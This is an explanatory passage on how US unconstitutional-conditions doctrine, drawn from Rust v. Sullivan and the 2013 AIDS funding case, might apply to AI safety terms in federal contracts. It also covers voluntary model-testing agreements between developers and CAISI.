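American courts generally don't allow the government to make a grant or contract conditional on a private recipient giving up a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech, even if nobody has a right to the money. The limits on conditions for states, which came up in the broadband dispute, are separate. Two Supreme Court cases show where the rule for private recipients applies.

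*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned 1988 rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the government had chosen to pay for some services and not others, and that a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate programme paid for with other money.

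In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down, by six to two, a funding condition that required groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared losing their trust. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished terms that define what a programme pays for from terms that use the money to control speech outside it. He put this condition in the second category because a group could not profess a belief to get the money and then deny it on its own time. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government should be able to choose partners who shared its aims.

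Both cases were about grants, but contractors have some protection too. In 1996 the Court let a Kansas rubbish hauler, Keen Umbehr, pursue his claim that a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. Judges in such cases weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic, but that the company would win even if it did.

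No court has applied these cases to the AI safety terms below, so the table is a prediction.

| Term | For the product the government buys | For everything the developer sells |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Almost certainly valid | Little problem under free speech law, but the agency may lack authority |
| Report serious failures | Almost certainly valid | Probably valid if the reports are factual |
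| Control what the model says | Probably valid | Probably invalid |

A duty to test regulates the developer's conduct more than its speech, so this doctrine offers little defence against it. The developer might do better to argue that no statute authorises such a broad term. President Biden faced this objection when he required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. In 2022 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia found that the purchasing statute he relied on probably did not allow the requirement. An agency could expect the same argument if it required a company to test models that the company sold only to banks.

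A reporting duty makes the developer speak, but it asks for facts, such as that a hospital's AI system gave 40 patients the wrong dose, rather than a belief like the one Congress demanded from the AIDS groups. The duty would be more legally doubtful if the company had to present the government's opinion as its own, for instance by declaring its models politically neutral.

Terms on what a model says are the most difficult. An agency that wants a chatbot without political opinions for its own staff is defining the product it buys, much as the government defined the family planning projects in *Rust*. If it refused to buy from any developer whose public chatbot expressed them, it would be using its purchases to control speech outside the contract. Trump's order mostly covers the models agencies buy, which is safer, though a developer with only one model may not be able to offer the government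 a different version from the public one.

This assumes that building a model is a form of speech. FIRE (2026), a free speech group, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices. A court could accept that argument for the values a developer trains into a chatbot but reject it for software that steers a drone. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) partly avoided this difficulty in its own brief by arguing that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions "outside relevant contracting", which describes Hegseth's boycott well but the narrower exclusion from the department's own systems less well.

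### Voluntary testing agreements

Developers also let the government test models that it isn't buying. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency that will also test DNA screening tools. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026.

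NIST announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their full texts. It said they set up a framework for the institute to get access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not mention a pass mark, a power to delay a release or a penalty for withholding a model.

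Such tests can still be useful. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had its own reasons to act quickly because an attack would have harmed its customers and reputation. It would have less reason to accept a finding that called for delaying a profitable model by six months.

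| | Purchase contract | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Mainly the version the agency buys | Major new models, including those for the public |
| What the developer gets | Payment | Free expert testing and a good relationship with officials |
| What happens if it stops cooperating | It can lose the contract and may owe money | No announced penalty |

The government could combine the two by buying only models that CAISI had tested, much as federally funded laboratories will have to buy DNA from approved suppliers. This condition would concern the product the agency buys, so *Rust* supports it. The testing could also protect other customers, because the federal and public versions of a model usually share most of their training. A developer that already gives CAISI early access would have little reason to refuse.

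Voluntary cooperation has also continued despite the dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before releasing its Mythos model to outside organisations in April 2026, even though it was suing the government at the time. It later gave government partners access to the model.
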